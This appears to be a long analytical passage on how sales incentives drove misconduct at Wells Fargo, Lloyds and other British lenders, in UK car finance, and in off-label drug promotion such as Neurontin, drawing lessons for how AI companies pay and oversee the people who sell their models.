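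People did use the ethics hotline, and about half of all its complaints concerned sales. It sent 4,261 allegations of sales misconduct in 2013 and 3,809 in 2014 to a monitoring team that Russ Anderson had run inside the branch business since 2012. The most serious allegations went straight to the bank's investigators, and the team screened the rest.

According to the OCC, when someone alleged that an employee had opened an account without permission, the team checked what share of the employee's new accounts lacked a signature. If the share was below 15% and no customer had complained, the team closed the case. If it was between 15% and 40%, the team emailed the employee's managers to recommend training. If it was above 40%, or if more than 100 accounts lacked a signature, the team contacted up to five of the employee's customers and generally needed three of them to confirm the problem before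 referring the case to investigators. One confirmed falsified record was also enough to refer a case.

Anyone who forged signatures could pass the first test, and the second was very lenient. If one in five of an employee's accounts were fake and all five customers answered truthfully, the chance that at least three would report a fake would be only about 6%. If half the accounts were fake, the chance would still be only 50%. In 2014 the team received 10,964 allegations that it did not have to refer directly, and it referred 693 of them, about 6%.

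The team also searched sales records for suspicious patterns. In 2013 it flagged employees who had changed more than 50 customers' phone numbers by one to three digits within three months, so an employee could falsify 50 numbers without being flagged. For simulated funding, it looked mainly for employees with 50 or more suspect accounts over five months. The search led to a wave of dismissals in Los Angeles and an article in the *Los Angeles Times*. Senior executives in central human resources worried that the division was firing people without asking why they cheated. The division then suspended the search in December 2013 to look for the cause, but left the sales goals largely unchanged.

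When the search resumed in July 2014, it flagged only employees above the 99.99th percentile for suspected simulated funding, about four people a month. In April 2015 the team lowered the cut-off to the 99.95th percentile, which raised the number to about 18. It is unclear why the bank chose those percentiles. A percentile cut-off limits the number of cases investigators have to handle, but it flags the same share of staff however many are cheating, so it cannot show whether the problem is growing.

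The OCC estimates that from 2013 to 2016 these searches caught about 700 employees, who had opened some 24,500 accounts with simulated funding. PwC found about a million such accounts. Both figures are rough, but the searches missed most of the misconduct even if PwC's figure was several times too high.

Russ Anderson's job was to manage these risks and to challenge the incentive plan if it encouraged misconduct. She helped end Jump into January, and her department grew from 261 people to 480 in 2015. But she acknowledged that between 2013 and 2016 she did not argue for lower goals, and she told the OCC she did not think the goals were causing the misconduct. Her boss was Tolstedt, who had set the goals and disliked criticism of them. Witnesses told the directors that Russ Anderson filtered what other control officers learned. The directors thought she and Tolstedt probably wanted freedom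 to fix the problem themselves, and did not mean to encourage it.

The OCC's findings against her are harsher. It found that in 2015 she told examiners of 190 dismissals for sales misconduct when she knew of at least 1,000 a year. It also found that she assured them that "no one loses their job because they did not meet sales goals" and did not mention the monitoring cut-offs. She said the examiners already had the dismissal figures and had never asked about cut-offs. No court ruled on the dispute, because the OCC settled while her appeal was pending.

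### The controls outside it

Internal investigations was the most independent of these groups. Its staff reported no pressure to drop cases when they spoke to the directors' lawyers, and they could recommend that employees be dismissed. Their head, Michael Bacon, repeatedly sent senior managers figures showing that misconduct was rising. In November 2013 he asked whether anyone really needed another monthly report to see that the problem was systemic. But he did not explain in his written reports what caused the misconduct or how to stop it, and he had no power to change sales goals. He lost his post in a reorganisation in 2014.

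The chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, had similar doubts from 2012, when the head of the West Coast branches told him that the goals were unrealistic. He asked the division to explain itself to the bank's risk committee of senior managers, most of whom found the presentation useless. Tolstedt told the West Coast head to stop talking to Loughlin. Loughlin had no authority to order a change, and the directors describe him as reduced to cajoling and persuading Tolstedt.

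He did have some leverage, though. He put sales practices on the board's list of significant risks in early 2014, and he and the head of human resources advised on whether to cut executives' pay. For 2014 he considered it a close call and recommended no cut. In February 2015 the risk report to the board lowered the rating for sales practices from high to medium risk. The rating was raised again in May, after the Los Angeles city attorney had sued the bank.

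Wells Fargo's lawyers saw the problem mainly as a series of employment disputes. They advised on dismissals from 2002 onwards, including a 2011 case in which 13 Californian bankers and tellers accused their managers of encouraging the cheating. Some lawyers worried about the bank's reputation. But the cases cost less than $1 million in total over a year and a half, and the department thought staff were cheating the bonus system more than the customers. Until the city's lawsuit, the department's senior lawyers did not treat the cases as a possible pattern of illegal conduct.

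Human resources had records on almost everything that mattered, including dismissals, turnover and complaints, but nobody put them together. Its staff in the branches answered to Tolstedt. The director of central human resources, Hope Hardison, chaired a committee with formal authority over every incentive plan, but in practice the branch business designed and reviewed its own. Hardison objected strongly in April 2014 when she heard how many people the branch business had fired the year before. Tolstedt phoned her afterwards to complain about bullying. By the end of that year, Hardison agreed with Loughlin that the branch business was making progress.

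The auditors checked whether the controls were carried out according to their procedures. In 2012 they concluded that service and quality measures adequately balanced the bonus plans. They based this mostly on the plan documents and did not interview bankers. In December 2013, the same month the division suspended its search for suspicious sales, they rated its detection of sales misconduct "Effective", partly because it found offenders and fired them. They rated the division's culture "Strong" in both 2013 and 2014. They thought the business itself was responsible for working out why people cheated.

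The board could have ended the goals at any time. Since at least 2002, its audit committee had received long quarterly reports that mentioned gaming, but they listed it alongside embezzlement and other staff offences. After the newspaper articles, directors asked more questions and got reassuring answers. In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked how many people the bank had fired. A draft presentation put the figure at about 1% of the division's employees in each of the two previous years. Someone removed the figure during a conference call, most likely because Russ Anderson argued that it was unreliable, and the committee learned of 230 dismissals from a single investigation. Investigators had counted 1,229 dismissals in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014.

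By October 2015 the bank's directors had serious doubts about Tolstedt, and Wells Fargo's report concedes that they should have pushed the chief executive, John Stumpf, to replace her sooner. In February 2016 the board's pay committee accepted his advice to treat her like the other senior executives. She left the division that July.

Executives who saw the dismissal figures often found them reassuring. Stumpf took a 1% dismissal rate to mean that the other 99% were doing their jobs correctly. But that figure included only people the bank had caught in a single year, and it depended on how hard the bank looked, as the monitoring cut-offs show.

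### Commission, fear of dismissal or loose management

The directors found that pressure to meet the goals mattered more than bonuses, though bonuses contributed and have been the focus of public discussion. Their lawyers read 1,341 files on employees who were dismissed or resigned, and the employees often blamed sales pressure but seldom mentioned bonus pay. This evidence is limited because the lawyers did not choose the files at random, and employees may have been more willing to admit to fear than to greed. The directors' explanation is still believable because the bonuses were small and because suspected simulated funding was common where managers were known for extreme pressure. Los Angeles and Orange County had the most suspected cases per employee, and Arizona had the third most.

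A small change to Inderst and Ottaviani's model shows why the threat of dismissal is different from commission. In their model, an honest agent keeps her salary w for certain, and so has something to lose by cheating. Suppose instead that an honest banker who misses her goal loses her job with probability d. If she cheats, she meets the goal and earns a bonus b, but the bank catches her with probability p and she gets nothing. Honesty then pays only if

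(1 − d) × w ≥ (1 − p) × (w + b), or equivalently w × (p − d) ≥ b × (1 − p)

If d is greater than p, she does better by cheating even when the bonus is zero, and no salary is high enough to change that. A bank that abolished commission but kept firing people for missing impossible goals would not have solved its problem.

Nobody knows the true values of d and p at Wells Fargo, and many bankers presumably stayed honest whatever the odds. The staff's beliefs matter more than the true values, and many thought they could lose their jobs for missing a goal. They also had reason to think that the bank caught few cheats. The same test applies to software companies. About half of the sellers in Bertuzzi's survey were missing quota, which is roughly what Wells Fargo's leaders expected of their regions. The danger depends on what happens to the sellers who miss.

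Bonuses still contributed to this, because they also rewarded the managers applying the pressure. Sales made up a third of the bonus requirements for district managers and 20% to 25% for more senior managers. The former head of enterprise risk told the OCC that there was far too much pressure in the system, starting with the incentive plan.

The timing is consistent with the goals having caused the misconduct. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, as the goals became harder to reach. The share of new accounts that customers funded fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. After the bank eased the goals in 2013, allegations declined and the funded share recovered. But the bank changed its training and monitoring at the same time, and more publicity can produce more allegations. The OCC doubts that overall misconduct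 declined, citing rising customer complaints in 2015 and a 39% increase in the monitoring team's cases by July 2016.

The directors' other main explanation is decentralised management. Wells Fargo told its divisions to run their businesses as if they owned them, and each had its own risk and human resources staff. Karp and Gonzalez, in *Lessons Learned from the Wells Fargo Sales Practices Investigation Report*, see the case as strong support for centralised and independent controls. Decentralisation explains well why the problem lasted so long, but not why bankers opened fake accounts. Centralised control would probably not have been enough. The lawyers, auditors and investigators all worked outside the branch business and knew about the misconduct, but none of them had both the duty to ask whether the sales goals caused it and the power to change the goals.

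An AI company could repeat this mistake if it moved its sales reviewers out of the sales department but let them judge only individual deals or sellers. Someone would also need the power to change a quota when too many doubtful deals came in, though dangerous sales may be too rare to form a pattern as clear as Wells Fargo's.

### Fines, lost pay and the cases against executives

In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million in penalties, plus compensation for customers, to settle with two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing its assets beyond their level at the end of 2017. A further settlement in February 2020 cost the bank $3 billion. The Federal Reserve lifted the asset cap in June 2025.

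The bank abolished product sales goals for its branches on 1 October 2016. By January 2017 it had a new pay plan with a higher share of fixed salary and bonuses based on customer service and keeping customers. It also moved thousands of risk staff out of the divisions and began emailing customers automatically when someone opened an account in their name. The email may be the most useful of these changes for catching unauthorised accounts, since it goes directly to the customer and does not depend on a file that the banker filled in.

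Wells Fargo (2017) reported taking back more than $180 million in pay from executives, including about $69 million from Stumpf and $67 million from Tolstedt. The bank called these sums clawbacks, although the executives had never received most of the money. Stumpf gave up $41 million in unvested shares, and the bank reclaimed $28 million that it had already paid him. Tolstedt lost $19 million in unvested shares and about $47 million in unexercised options. An employer can withhold pay it still holds more easily than it can recover money it has already paid, which matters for the design of clawbacks.

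These sums came late, and only after outside authorities had acted. In early 2016, the bank itself cut some managers' bonuses by 1% to 3% because of sales misconduct.

The OCC charged five former executives in January 2020 and settled with others, including Stumpf, who paid $17.5 million and accepted a ban from banking. Tolstedt, who was also banned, was the only executive to face criminal charges. She pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and was sentenced to probation with six months of home confinement.

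Three executives continued to contest the charges against them. In January 2025, the OCC banned Russ Anderson from banking and ordered her to pay $10 million. It also fined the former chief auditor, David Julian, $7 million and his colleague Paul McLinko $1.5 million (OCC, 2025). All three appealed. In April 2025, the OCC settled with Julian for $100,000 and with McLinko for $50,000 (OCC, 2025).

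American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports that the OCC settled with Russ Anderson later in 2025 without requiring her to pay anything. She can work in banking again if she shows her employer the settlement order. Her lawyers said the case never had merit, and the OCC said all its actions were justified. The retired judge who had heard the case guessed that the agency expected to lose in the appeals courts. Loughlin, who had been asking about sales pressure since 2012, had settled for $1.25 million, more than twelve times what the chief auditor paid.

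## British banks: bonus schemes, fines and a ban on commission

Wells Fargo's branch bonuses were small, and its staff mostly feared losing their jobs. British banks paid much larger bonuses, and some also tied salaries to sales. In 2013 the regulator fined Lloyds, one of the biggest of these banks, and published how much a seller could gain from one extra sale. The regulator had also just banned investment companies from paying commission to financial advisers, so there is evidence from Britain on what happens when commission is banned.

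### Insurance sold beside loans

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers a borrower's repayments if he falls ill or loses his job. British lenders sold it alongside loans, mortgages and credit cards, usually in the same conversation. A customer focused on the loan may not realise that the insurance is a separate product he can refuse. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated these sales until April 2013, when it became the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to the FSA's *Risks to customers from financial incentives* (2013), mis-selling of this kind happened many times with PPI.

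The same document describes a lender whose staff could earn bonuses of up to 100% of their basic salary for selling loans and PPI, but only if at least half their customers took PPI. A seller at 48% near the end of the period could lose her whole bonus over a few customers. Alliance & Leicester, which the FSA disciplined in 2008, paid advisers much more for selling PPI than for selling the loan. At Liverpool Victoria Banking Services, another 2008 case, bonuses could reach two-thirds of salary, and team leaders also earned more when their teams sold more PPI.

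Bonuses were probably not the whole cause. Lenders made a great deal of money from PPI, so they would have wanted their staff to sell it under any pay scheme. They later had to give much of that money back, and compensation across the industry ran to tens of billions of pounds. Lloyds alone had set aside £6.325 billion by the third quarter of 2013, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2013), its decision on the bank's bonus schemes.

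### The pay features the regulator judged risky

Between September 2010 and September 2011, the FSA examined sales pay at 22 banks, insurers, investment firms and building societies. It published its findings in September 2012 and final guidance in January 2013. Twenty of the 22 firms had pay features that made mis-selling more likely, and in six of them the risk was significant. Eleven of the 20 were not controlling the risk properly.

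| Pay feature | How it tempts the seller |
|---|---|
| Retrospective accelerator | Passing a target raises the rate on all sales in the period, including earlier ones. One firm multiplied bonuses by up to eight. |
| Ordinary accelerator | Sales above target pay more, so staff rush to close them before the period ends. |
| Variable salary | Basic pay rises or falls with sales. One firm's top band earned over three times its lower band. |
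| Bias between products | Staff can earn a large bonus only by selling the favoured product. |
| Minimum sales of each product | Staff lose the bonus if they miss one minimum, as in the PPI example. |
| Commission only | Staff must keep selling to pay their own bills. |
| High pay for add-ons | Staff earn too much for a second product that customers may not know is optional. |

The FSA put all of these in its more serious category. It thought a firm was very unlikely to be able to control the risks of a retrospective accelerator. The AI seller in the earlier example earns $52,500 from her doubtful $400,000 contract, because the higher rate applies only to sales above quota. Under a retrospective accelerator, the higher rate would apply to the whole year's sales, and the contract would pay her $202,500, more than her salary. The ordinary accelerator is on the list too, so a standard software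 pay plan would have counted as high-risk in a British bank.

Many firms had tried to reward careful selling, with mixed results. One took away a quarterly bonus when its checkers found bad advice, but let the adviser keep monthly bonuses that could exceed £7,000 over the same three months. Another doubled the monthly bonus of staff who made no more than one mistake, but treated misspelling a name as seriously as concealing a product limitation. Clawback could become a routine expense for sellers. One seller lost £19,000 of bonus, probably mostly because of cancelled sales, but still kept £40,000. The firm could not show that it had properly investigated the reasons for the loss.

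The FSA also doubted that reviewers could detect much from paperwork, since a written file rarely shows that a seller pressed a customer or left something out. In one phone recording, sales staff agreed to overcharge a customer before they rang him, and one of them said, "This is going to make my target". Better firms sent in mystery shoppers with recording equipment, or had a separate team phone customers to check that sellers had explained the product. Asking customers whether they were satisfied was much less useful, because a misled customer may be happy with the purchase. Software companies often sell by video call, so an AI company could record and sample these conversations fairly cheaply.

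The guidance did not ban any form of pay. The FSA received 58 responses to its draft and made few changes. Mortgage Soup's *New FSA guidance over incentive schemes* reports that some respondents thought sales targets and performance management caused more mis-selling than bonuses did. The Wells Fargo case gives their view some support. The FSA told firms to control those pressures too, and not to let the risk move from bonus schemes to targets and performance management.

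### What a sale was worth at Lloyds

The review assessed pay plans and controls but did not measure how many customers bought the wrong product. It led to one enforcement case, which the FCA later confirmed was against Lloyds Banking Group. In December 2013 the FCA fined the group's two banks £28 million for failing to control their sales incentives between January 2010 and March 2012. This was the largest fine for retail conduct failings up to then, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA hits Lloyds Bank with largest ever retail fine of £28m* (2013).

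The case covered about 1,900 advisers in branches of Lloyds TSB, Halifax and Bank of Scotland. They sold investments and protection policies, such as life insurance and critical illness cover. Lloyds wanted more protection sales, partly because they were more profitable. A protection policy earned the bank an average commission of £600, compared with £60 for a regular investment plan. Advisers collected points for each sale and could check their sales daily.

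The table follows a middle-tier Lloyds TSB adviser with a basic salary of £33,706, or about £2,808 a month.

| Sales as a share of target | Effect on pay |
|---|---|
| Below 90% over nine months | Salary could fall to £25,927, or to £18,189 with a two-tier demotion |
| 99% | No bonus |
| 100% | £420 for the month, or up to £980 with an additional quarterly bonus |
| 102% | £477 for the month, before any additional bonus |
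| 138% | £1,488 for the month, before any additional bonus, and promotion if sustained for three quarters |

Promotion from this tier raised the basic salary to £46,671.

Staff guidance called the payment for reaching 100% a "champagne bonus". The sale that took this adviser to 100% could earn her £980, about 35% of a month's salary, while a sale that took her from 100% to 101% added about £28. To qualify for the additional bonus, advisers also had to meet minimum sales of each product type, with a higher minimum for protection.

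A demoted adviser stayed on the lower salary for at least nine months, which would have cost this one more than £5,800. Lloyds TSB demoted 143 advisers in 2011 and promoted 105, while Halifax demoted 145 and promoted 12. Advisers in these branches were nominally salaried, but their pay worked much like delayed commission.

Halifax paid bonuses once an adviser reached 95% of target. After a change in October 2010, each percentage point between 95% and 100% was worth £170 a month to a middle-tier adviser, and each point above 100% about £28. Before the change the figures were £137 and about £61, so the new scheme put even more weight on the last few points before the target. Until the end of 2010, Halifax and Bank of Scotland advisers could also take bonuses in advance. If they then missed the quarterly target, they had to repay the money from future bonuses.

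The bank also offered one-off prizes. In September 2010, a competition called "grand in your hand" paid £1,000 to advisers who met that month's sales targets, passed the bank's quality test and had a required share of their earlier policies still in force. A "Christmas cracker" competition offered food hampers or wine to top sellers who had sold at least 50 products in the quarter.

### What advisers did near the thresholds

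The best evidence of how advisers behaved comes from a small review at Halifax. It covered 31 advisers who had been at risk of demotion in May 2011 and escaped it by selling more in June. Reviewers had concerns about four of them, who had sold policies to themselves, relatives or branch colleagues, or made several sales on one day in the last week of the quarter. One of the four owed nearly £5,000 in bonuses he had taken in advance. He sold himself and his wife expensive life and critical illness cover that they apparently could not afford, and sold a policy to a colleague, who later cancelled it.

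Four out of 31 is suggestive, but the review had no comparison group of advisers who were safe from demotion. It also found the most obvious cases. If an adviser had persuaded a stranger to buy too much life insurance, the file would have looked more ordinary.

A larger review covered sales by the 420 advisers whose records seemed riskiest, about 12% of the total. Early results suggested that 14% of the files would prove to be unsuitable sales. The rate for all advisers was probably lower, because the bank had picked the ones it suspected. The FCA fined Lloyds for weak controls and did not find that the bonuses had caused a particular amount of harm. It noted that customers with unsuitable investments may have lost little, because the stock market had risen.

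### Why the quality checks failed

Lloyds relied mainly on what it called a risk gateway, a quality test that advisers had to pass to receive a bonus or promotion. The test did not determine whether a sale went ahead.

At Lloyds TSB, the test added up penalty points on ten measures, and an adviser failed at 75. Until July 2011, bad advice could add at most 25 points, poor paperwork 20 and upheld complaints 25. Low sales could add up to 40, more than bad advice could. An adviser who sold plenty of both product types got only 2 points for sales. Even with the worst possible scores for advice, paperwork and complaints, that adviser would have had 72 points from these four measures, and could still have passed if the other six added fewer than three.

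It was hard for an adviser to get the worst score for advice, because the bank assumed that every unchecked sale was suitable. If an adviser made 100 sales and the bank checked two and failed both, it recorded a pass rate of 98%. Checkers also chose files by the type of customer and product, and paid no special attention to advisers close to a bonus or a demotion. They checked few of the sales that the bonuses encouraged most. Between March and May 2011, Lloyds TSB checked 1% of its protection sales.

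Lloyds TSB paid bonuses to 229 advisers for a period in which every sale the bank had checked was unsuitable or potentially unsuitable. Their sales overall may have been better than this suggests, because the bank often checked only one file a month, too few to tell a careless adviser from an unlucky one. Lloyds took back the points for sales it found unsuitable, but advisers could see the loss in their daily figures and make it up by selling something else before the deadline.

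The people above the advisers did little to correct this. Each local sales manager supervised about seven advisers and earned a bonus that depended on those advisers' sales. The pay committee tracked how many advisers failed the gateway but did not understand how much bad advice the gateway let through. Lloyds TSB had abolished an earlier form of automatic demotion in 2004 after an internal review of how fairly it treated customers. It introduced a milder version in 2011 without considering why it had dropped the first.

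The fine, which Lloyds paid only after the regulator happened to review its pay plans, was about 13% of the £212 million in commission that the two banks had earned on these sales. It would not by itself have made the scheme unprofitable. The money set aside for PPI compensation was more than 200 times larger than the fine, and was probably the stronger warning to other banks. Lloyds began changing the scheme in October 2011, after the regulator's visit, and had removed automatic demotion by the end of February 2012.

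### The ban on commission for investment advice

The Retail Distribution Review, which the FSA launched in 2006, dealt with the commission that investment companies paid advisers for recommending their products. The law firm Howard Kennedy (2023) dates the new rules to 31 December 2012. They required advisers to charge customers directly and to hold higher qualifications. An advice firm could still pay its own staff according to how much revenue they brought in.

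The consultancy Europe Economics studied the early effects for the FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014). Sales of products that had paid high commission fell, and sales of those that had paid little or none rose. The growth of online investment platforms explains part of the shift, but not the sudden change when the rules took effect. There was no comparison group, and the new qualifications may have contributed. Still, the timing is good evidence that commission had been influencing advice.

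Product charges fell by at least the amount of the old commission. Advice became more expensive for at least some customers, and Europe Economics could not tell whether the total cost of investing had risen or fallen. By 2020 customers paid an average of 2.4% of the amount invested for initial advice, then 1.9% a year for continuing advice and the investments, according to the FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020). For someone with £150,000, roughly the average for advised customers, that is £3,600 at the start and £2,850 a year after that.

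The ban left some conflicts of interest in place. Most firms chose to charge for advice only if the customer invested. An adviser paid this way no longer gains by recommending one company's fund over another's, but still earns nothing for telling a customer to keep his money in the bank. Among firms that offered both one-off and continuing advice, over 90% of new customers paid for the continuing kind. Most firms said this was the customer's choice.

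A similar ban in the AI industry would apply to consultants and resellers who advise a business on which model to buy while taking money from a developer. It could make their recommendations more honest. But if they were paid only when the business bought something, the ban would do less to stop them from recommending a powerful model to a business that shouldn't have one.

### Whether poorer clients lost advice

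Critics of the ban argued that people with small savings would not pay hundreds of pounds for advice that had seemed free, and that advisers would concentrate on the rich. Some banks stopped giving investment advice around the time of the ban. Europe Economics accepted that bank advisers had been good at getting people to invest who would not have looked for advice, but it thought the banks also had other reasons to stop. It found that some advice firms were turning towards wealthier clients, but that most advisers could still take on more customers. It saw little evidence that advice had become much less available.

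The Association of Professional Financial Advisers, a trade body, was less satisfied, pointing out that the number of advisers had fallen since the reform (APFA 2014). The decline does not seem to have lasted. Investment Executive, citing the FCA's 2020 findings, reports that numbers rose by about 4% from 35,000 in 2012.

Advice goes mainly to richer people. In the FCA's 2020 survey, 38% of adults with more than £250,000 to invest had taken regulated advice in the past year, compared with 17% of all those with more than £10,000. Advice firms were under little competitive pressure to attract less wealthy customers. Automated advice cost less than half as much per year, but only 1.3% of adults had used it. These figures date from seven years after the ban, so they can't show how much of the gap existed before it. The number of people taking advice rose from 3.1 million in 2017 to 4.1 million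 in 2020, and most people who went without said they did not need it.

I think the objection is partly right. Commission had paid for someone to approach customers who would never have approached an adviser, and some of them were better off for it. In an FCA illustration, £10,000 left in cash from 2008 to 2018 grew to £11,720, while the same sum invested grew to £21,905. The difference is large, even though starting in a financial crisis makes investing look better than it otherwise would. But some of the lost advice was not worth having, because the advisers whom poorer customers met in bank branches included those at Lloyds.

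### Car dealers who set the interest rate

A British car dealer often arranges the customer's loan as well as selling the car. Under discretionary commission, the lender let the dealer choose the interest rate within a range and paid more commission for a higher rate. Suppose a customer borrows £10,000 over four years and would qualify for a rate of 6%. If the dealer charges 9%, the customer pays about £670 more in interest, and the dealer receives part of it. The customer may need the loan and be able to afford it easily, but he is paying too much and has no easy way to find out.

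The FCA banned this arrangement in January 2021 but still allowed dealers to earn commission that did not depend on the interest rate. This was much narrower than the ban on commission for investment advice. It removed the reward for changing the one term that dealers could use to the customer's disadvantage. An AI company could take the same approach to safeguards by continuing to pay commission on the price of a contract while taking decisions about monitoring and content filters away from the sales team.

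Customers who had already overpaid went to court. In August 2025 the Supreme Court rejected the broadest claims, ruling that dealers did not owe car buyers a trustee's undivided loyalty. But it upheld one customer's claim that his loan was unfair, partly because the commission was very large and he had not known about it. The FCA then drew up an industry-wide compensation scheme.

Ingham (2026), in *Car finance payouts pushed back to 2027*, put the cost of the compensation scheme at £9 billion, with an average payment of £829 across 12.1 million agreements. Legal challenges from carmakers made payment unlikely before 2027. Wraight (2026), in *FCA backs early car finance offers that match scheme, with acceptance final*, reported that in November 2026 the FCA allowed lenders to make early offers matching the scheme, although customers who accept give up any further claim. Later that month Jervis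 (2026), in *£10 error could delay car finance scandal compensation for millions of drivers*, reported a mistake in the scheme's calculations that could leave some customers underpaid and cause further delay. The oldest agreements date from 2007, so some buyers will have waited about twenty years for compensation.

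## Off-label drug promotion: selling beyond the approved use

Medicines have a clearer sales limit than British bank products, which regulators had to check file by file to see whether they suited the customer. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each medicine for particular uses, and marketing it for any other use is called off-label promotion. American drug companies have paid billions of dollars to settle charges of this. The lawsuits describe how sales staff came to promote medicines for unapproved uses, even though everyone in the business knew about the limit.

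### What a doctor may do and a company may not

To get FDA approval for a use of a drug, a company normally has to submit two favourable trials in which patients are randomly assigned to get the drug or not, and neither they nor their doctors know who got it. *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, federal judge Saris's (2010) ruling against the drug company Pfizer, sets out this standard. The drug's label then lists the approved uses and doses.

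Doctors may prescribe a drug for uses its label doesn't cover, such as another disease, younger patients or a higher dose. Vilhelmsson, Davis and Mulinari (2016), in *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation*, note that this is common in cancer treatment, children's medicine and palliative care, and that some of it is supported by good evidence or is unavoidable. But much of it lacks enough evidence, and some has seriously harmed patients.

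A drug company may discuss an unapproved use if a doctor asks about it, but may not raise the subject itself. Promoting an unapproved use could spread it before anyone has properly tested it. It would also weaken the reason to run trials, since a company that could sell a drug for every use after getting one approved would gain little from testing the rest.

The rule has always been contested, because it can keep useful information from doctors. In 2007 the FDA drafted guidance that would have let companies hand out journal articles about unapproved uses. Waxman (2007), a congressman who led the main oversight committee, objected that the guidance would "open the door to abusive marketing practices". In 2012 a federal appeals court in New York overturned the conviction of Alfred Caronia, who had promoted the sleep drug Xyrem for unapproved uses. Two of the three judges held that the government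 could not punish a salesman merely for truthful speech about a lawful use. The decision binds courts in only three states, and it does not protect false or misleading claims.

### What whistleblowers reported

Caronia worked for Orphan Medical, one of the companies in the main study of how off-label promotion works. *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals* (Kesselheim, Mello and Studdert, 2011) collected complaints that whistleblowers had filed under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The Act applies to medicines because the government pays for many prescriptions. The study covered cases from January 1996 to October 2010 in which the Justice Department had investigated and joined the suit. In these 18 cases, 55 whistleblowers, 39 of them sales representatives, filed 41 complaints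 against drug makers. Sixteen of the cases had settled, for $7.9 billion in total.

In 35 of the complaints, the company allegedly promoted the drug for a different disease. In 22, it allegedly promoted the drug for a variation of the approved use, such as a milder form of the illness or a younger patient, and in 14, at a different dose.

| Alleged practice | Complaints, out of 41 | Share |
|---|---|---|
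| Gifts, fees or other money for doctors | 35 | 85% |
| False or one-sided accounts of the evidence | 31 | 76% |
| Influence over doctors' continuing education | 22 | 54% |
| Influence over journal articles | 20 | 49% |
| Advice to doctors on getting insurers to pay | 18 | 44% |
| Legal warnings that staff took to be a sham | 16 | 39% |
| Staff pay tied to off-label sales | 15 | 37% |
| Direct orders to conceal the activity | 12 | 29% |

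Fifteen complaints described pay that directly rewarded off-label selling. One company ran a contest to see which staff best followed its off-label marketing programme, and another allegedly paid employees not to report what was going on. A whistleblower said Orphan Medical set quotas that representatives could meet only by selling the drug for uses beyond the rare condition for which the FDA had approved it. She also said management wanted higher revenue in order to sell the company.

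With a quota of that kind, a company doesn't need to tell its representatives to break the rules. If a territory has 200 patients with the approved condition and the quota is 300 patients, a representative who reached all 200 would still need 100 patients without it. An AI company could check its own quotas by estimating how much acceptable customers in each territory are likely to buy. If the quotas add up to more than that, the company is relying on sales it would not want to defend.

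The 37% figure probably understates the role of sales pay. An American prescription normally lists the drug and the dose but not the disease, so an ordinary incentive plan that pays sales reps for prescriptions also pays them for off-label ones, unless the company takes steps to exclude them. A whistleblower might not think such a plan worth mentioning.

These figures count allegations. No judge or jury tested the complaints at a full trial, the whistleblowers stood to gain money, and their lawyers wrote the complaints to fit the law on fraud. Companies often faced several complaints each, including eight against Pfizer, which may inflate some of the counts. Kesselheim and colleagues also had no comparison group of companies that promoted their drugs only for approved uses, so the study can't show whether the accused companies' pay plans were different.

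The misconduct regulators learn about depends heavily on who complains. In Britain an industry body handles most complaints about drug marketing, and Vilhelmsson and colleagues found that competitors lodged 57% of the complaints that led to off-label rulings between 2003 and 2012. Competitors see advertisements and leaflets, and 70 of the 72 rulings on attempts to influence prescribers concerned printed material. Only two of the 74 off-label rulings described anything a company had done to its own staff, compared with 37 of the 41 American complaints. This is more likely because nobody with inside knowledge was reporting than because British drug companies behaved better.

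### Neurontin

The first case in the American study, Neurontin, became the best documented. In December 1993 the FDA approved the drug, at up to 1,800 milligrams a day, as an additional treatment for adults whose epilepsy was not controlled well enough by other drugs. Parke-Davis, the Warner-Lambert division that made Neurontin, expected it to earn $500 million over the life of the patent. An executive then proposed a "strategic swerve" towards other conditions, including nerve pain and bipolar disorder. When Pfizer bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, it estimated that 87.5% of Neurontin prescriptions were for something other than epilepsy. In 2003 alone, the drug's sales exceeded $2 billion.

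Warner-Lambert chose not to seek approval for Neurontin's uses outside epilepsy. According to the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million* (2004), the company feared that approval would help generic versions compete with a successor drug it was developing. It had asked the FDA to approve Neurontin for use on its own to treat epileptic seizures, and promoted it for that use even after the FDA refused.

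#### Which doctors the representatives visited

Steinman, Harper and colleagues (2007), in *Characteristics and Impact of Drug Detailing for Gabapentin*, used 116 forms, mostly from 1996, that doctors had filled in for a market research firm after sales visits. Of these visits, 56% were to doctors who were not neurologists, most of them in general or internal medicine. In 38% of visits the main message included an unapproved use. The typical visit lasted five minutes. Afterwards 46% of the doctors said they would prescribe or recommend gabapentin more, and none said less. Doctors who had heard about unapproved uses were about as likely to say they would prescribe or recommend it more as those who had heard only about approved ones.

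The market research firm chose which doctors to recruit, so the 56% does not reliably measure where the representatives spent their time. A general practitioner may also have patients with epilepsy. The Justice Department's sentencing memorandum, as quoted by the opinion site OpEdNews (2006), is better evidence of deliberate targeting. It describes a meeting in Hawaii in April 2000, for which the company picked doctors who used Neurontin only off-label, flew them to a resort for two nights and gave them three hours of talks, all on unapproved uses.

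The settlement announcement does not explain how Parke-Davis set its sales targets. But if representatives earned a fixed amount for every Neurontin prescription, then by 2000 about $87 of every $100 in commission came from uses other than epilepsy. Excluding those prescriptions would have cut representatives' commissions by that much, and a manager would have found it very hard to get the sales force to accept the change.

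A company can choose to exclude off-label prescriptions from a representative's commission. In American Medical News (2009), a consultant named Wright, whose firm designed the incentive plans for half of American drug makers, explained that companies can see from prescription data which doctors use a drug off-label in risky ways. The company can then take those doctors off the representative's call list, so that the representative earns nothing from those prescriptions. Wright was describing his own clients' good practice, so he may have portrayed it too favorably. Parke-Davis evidently had similar information about its doctors and used it to decide which ones to invite to Hawaii.

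#### What the lawyers and scientists did

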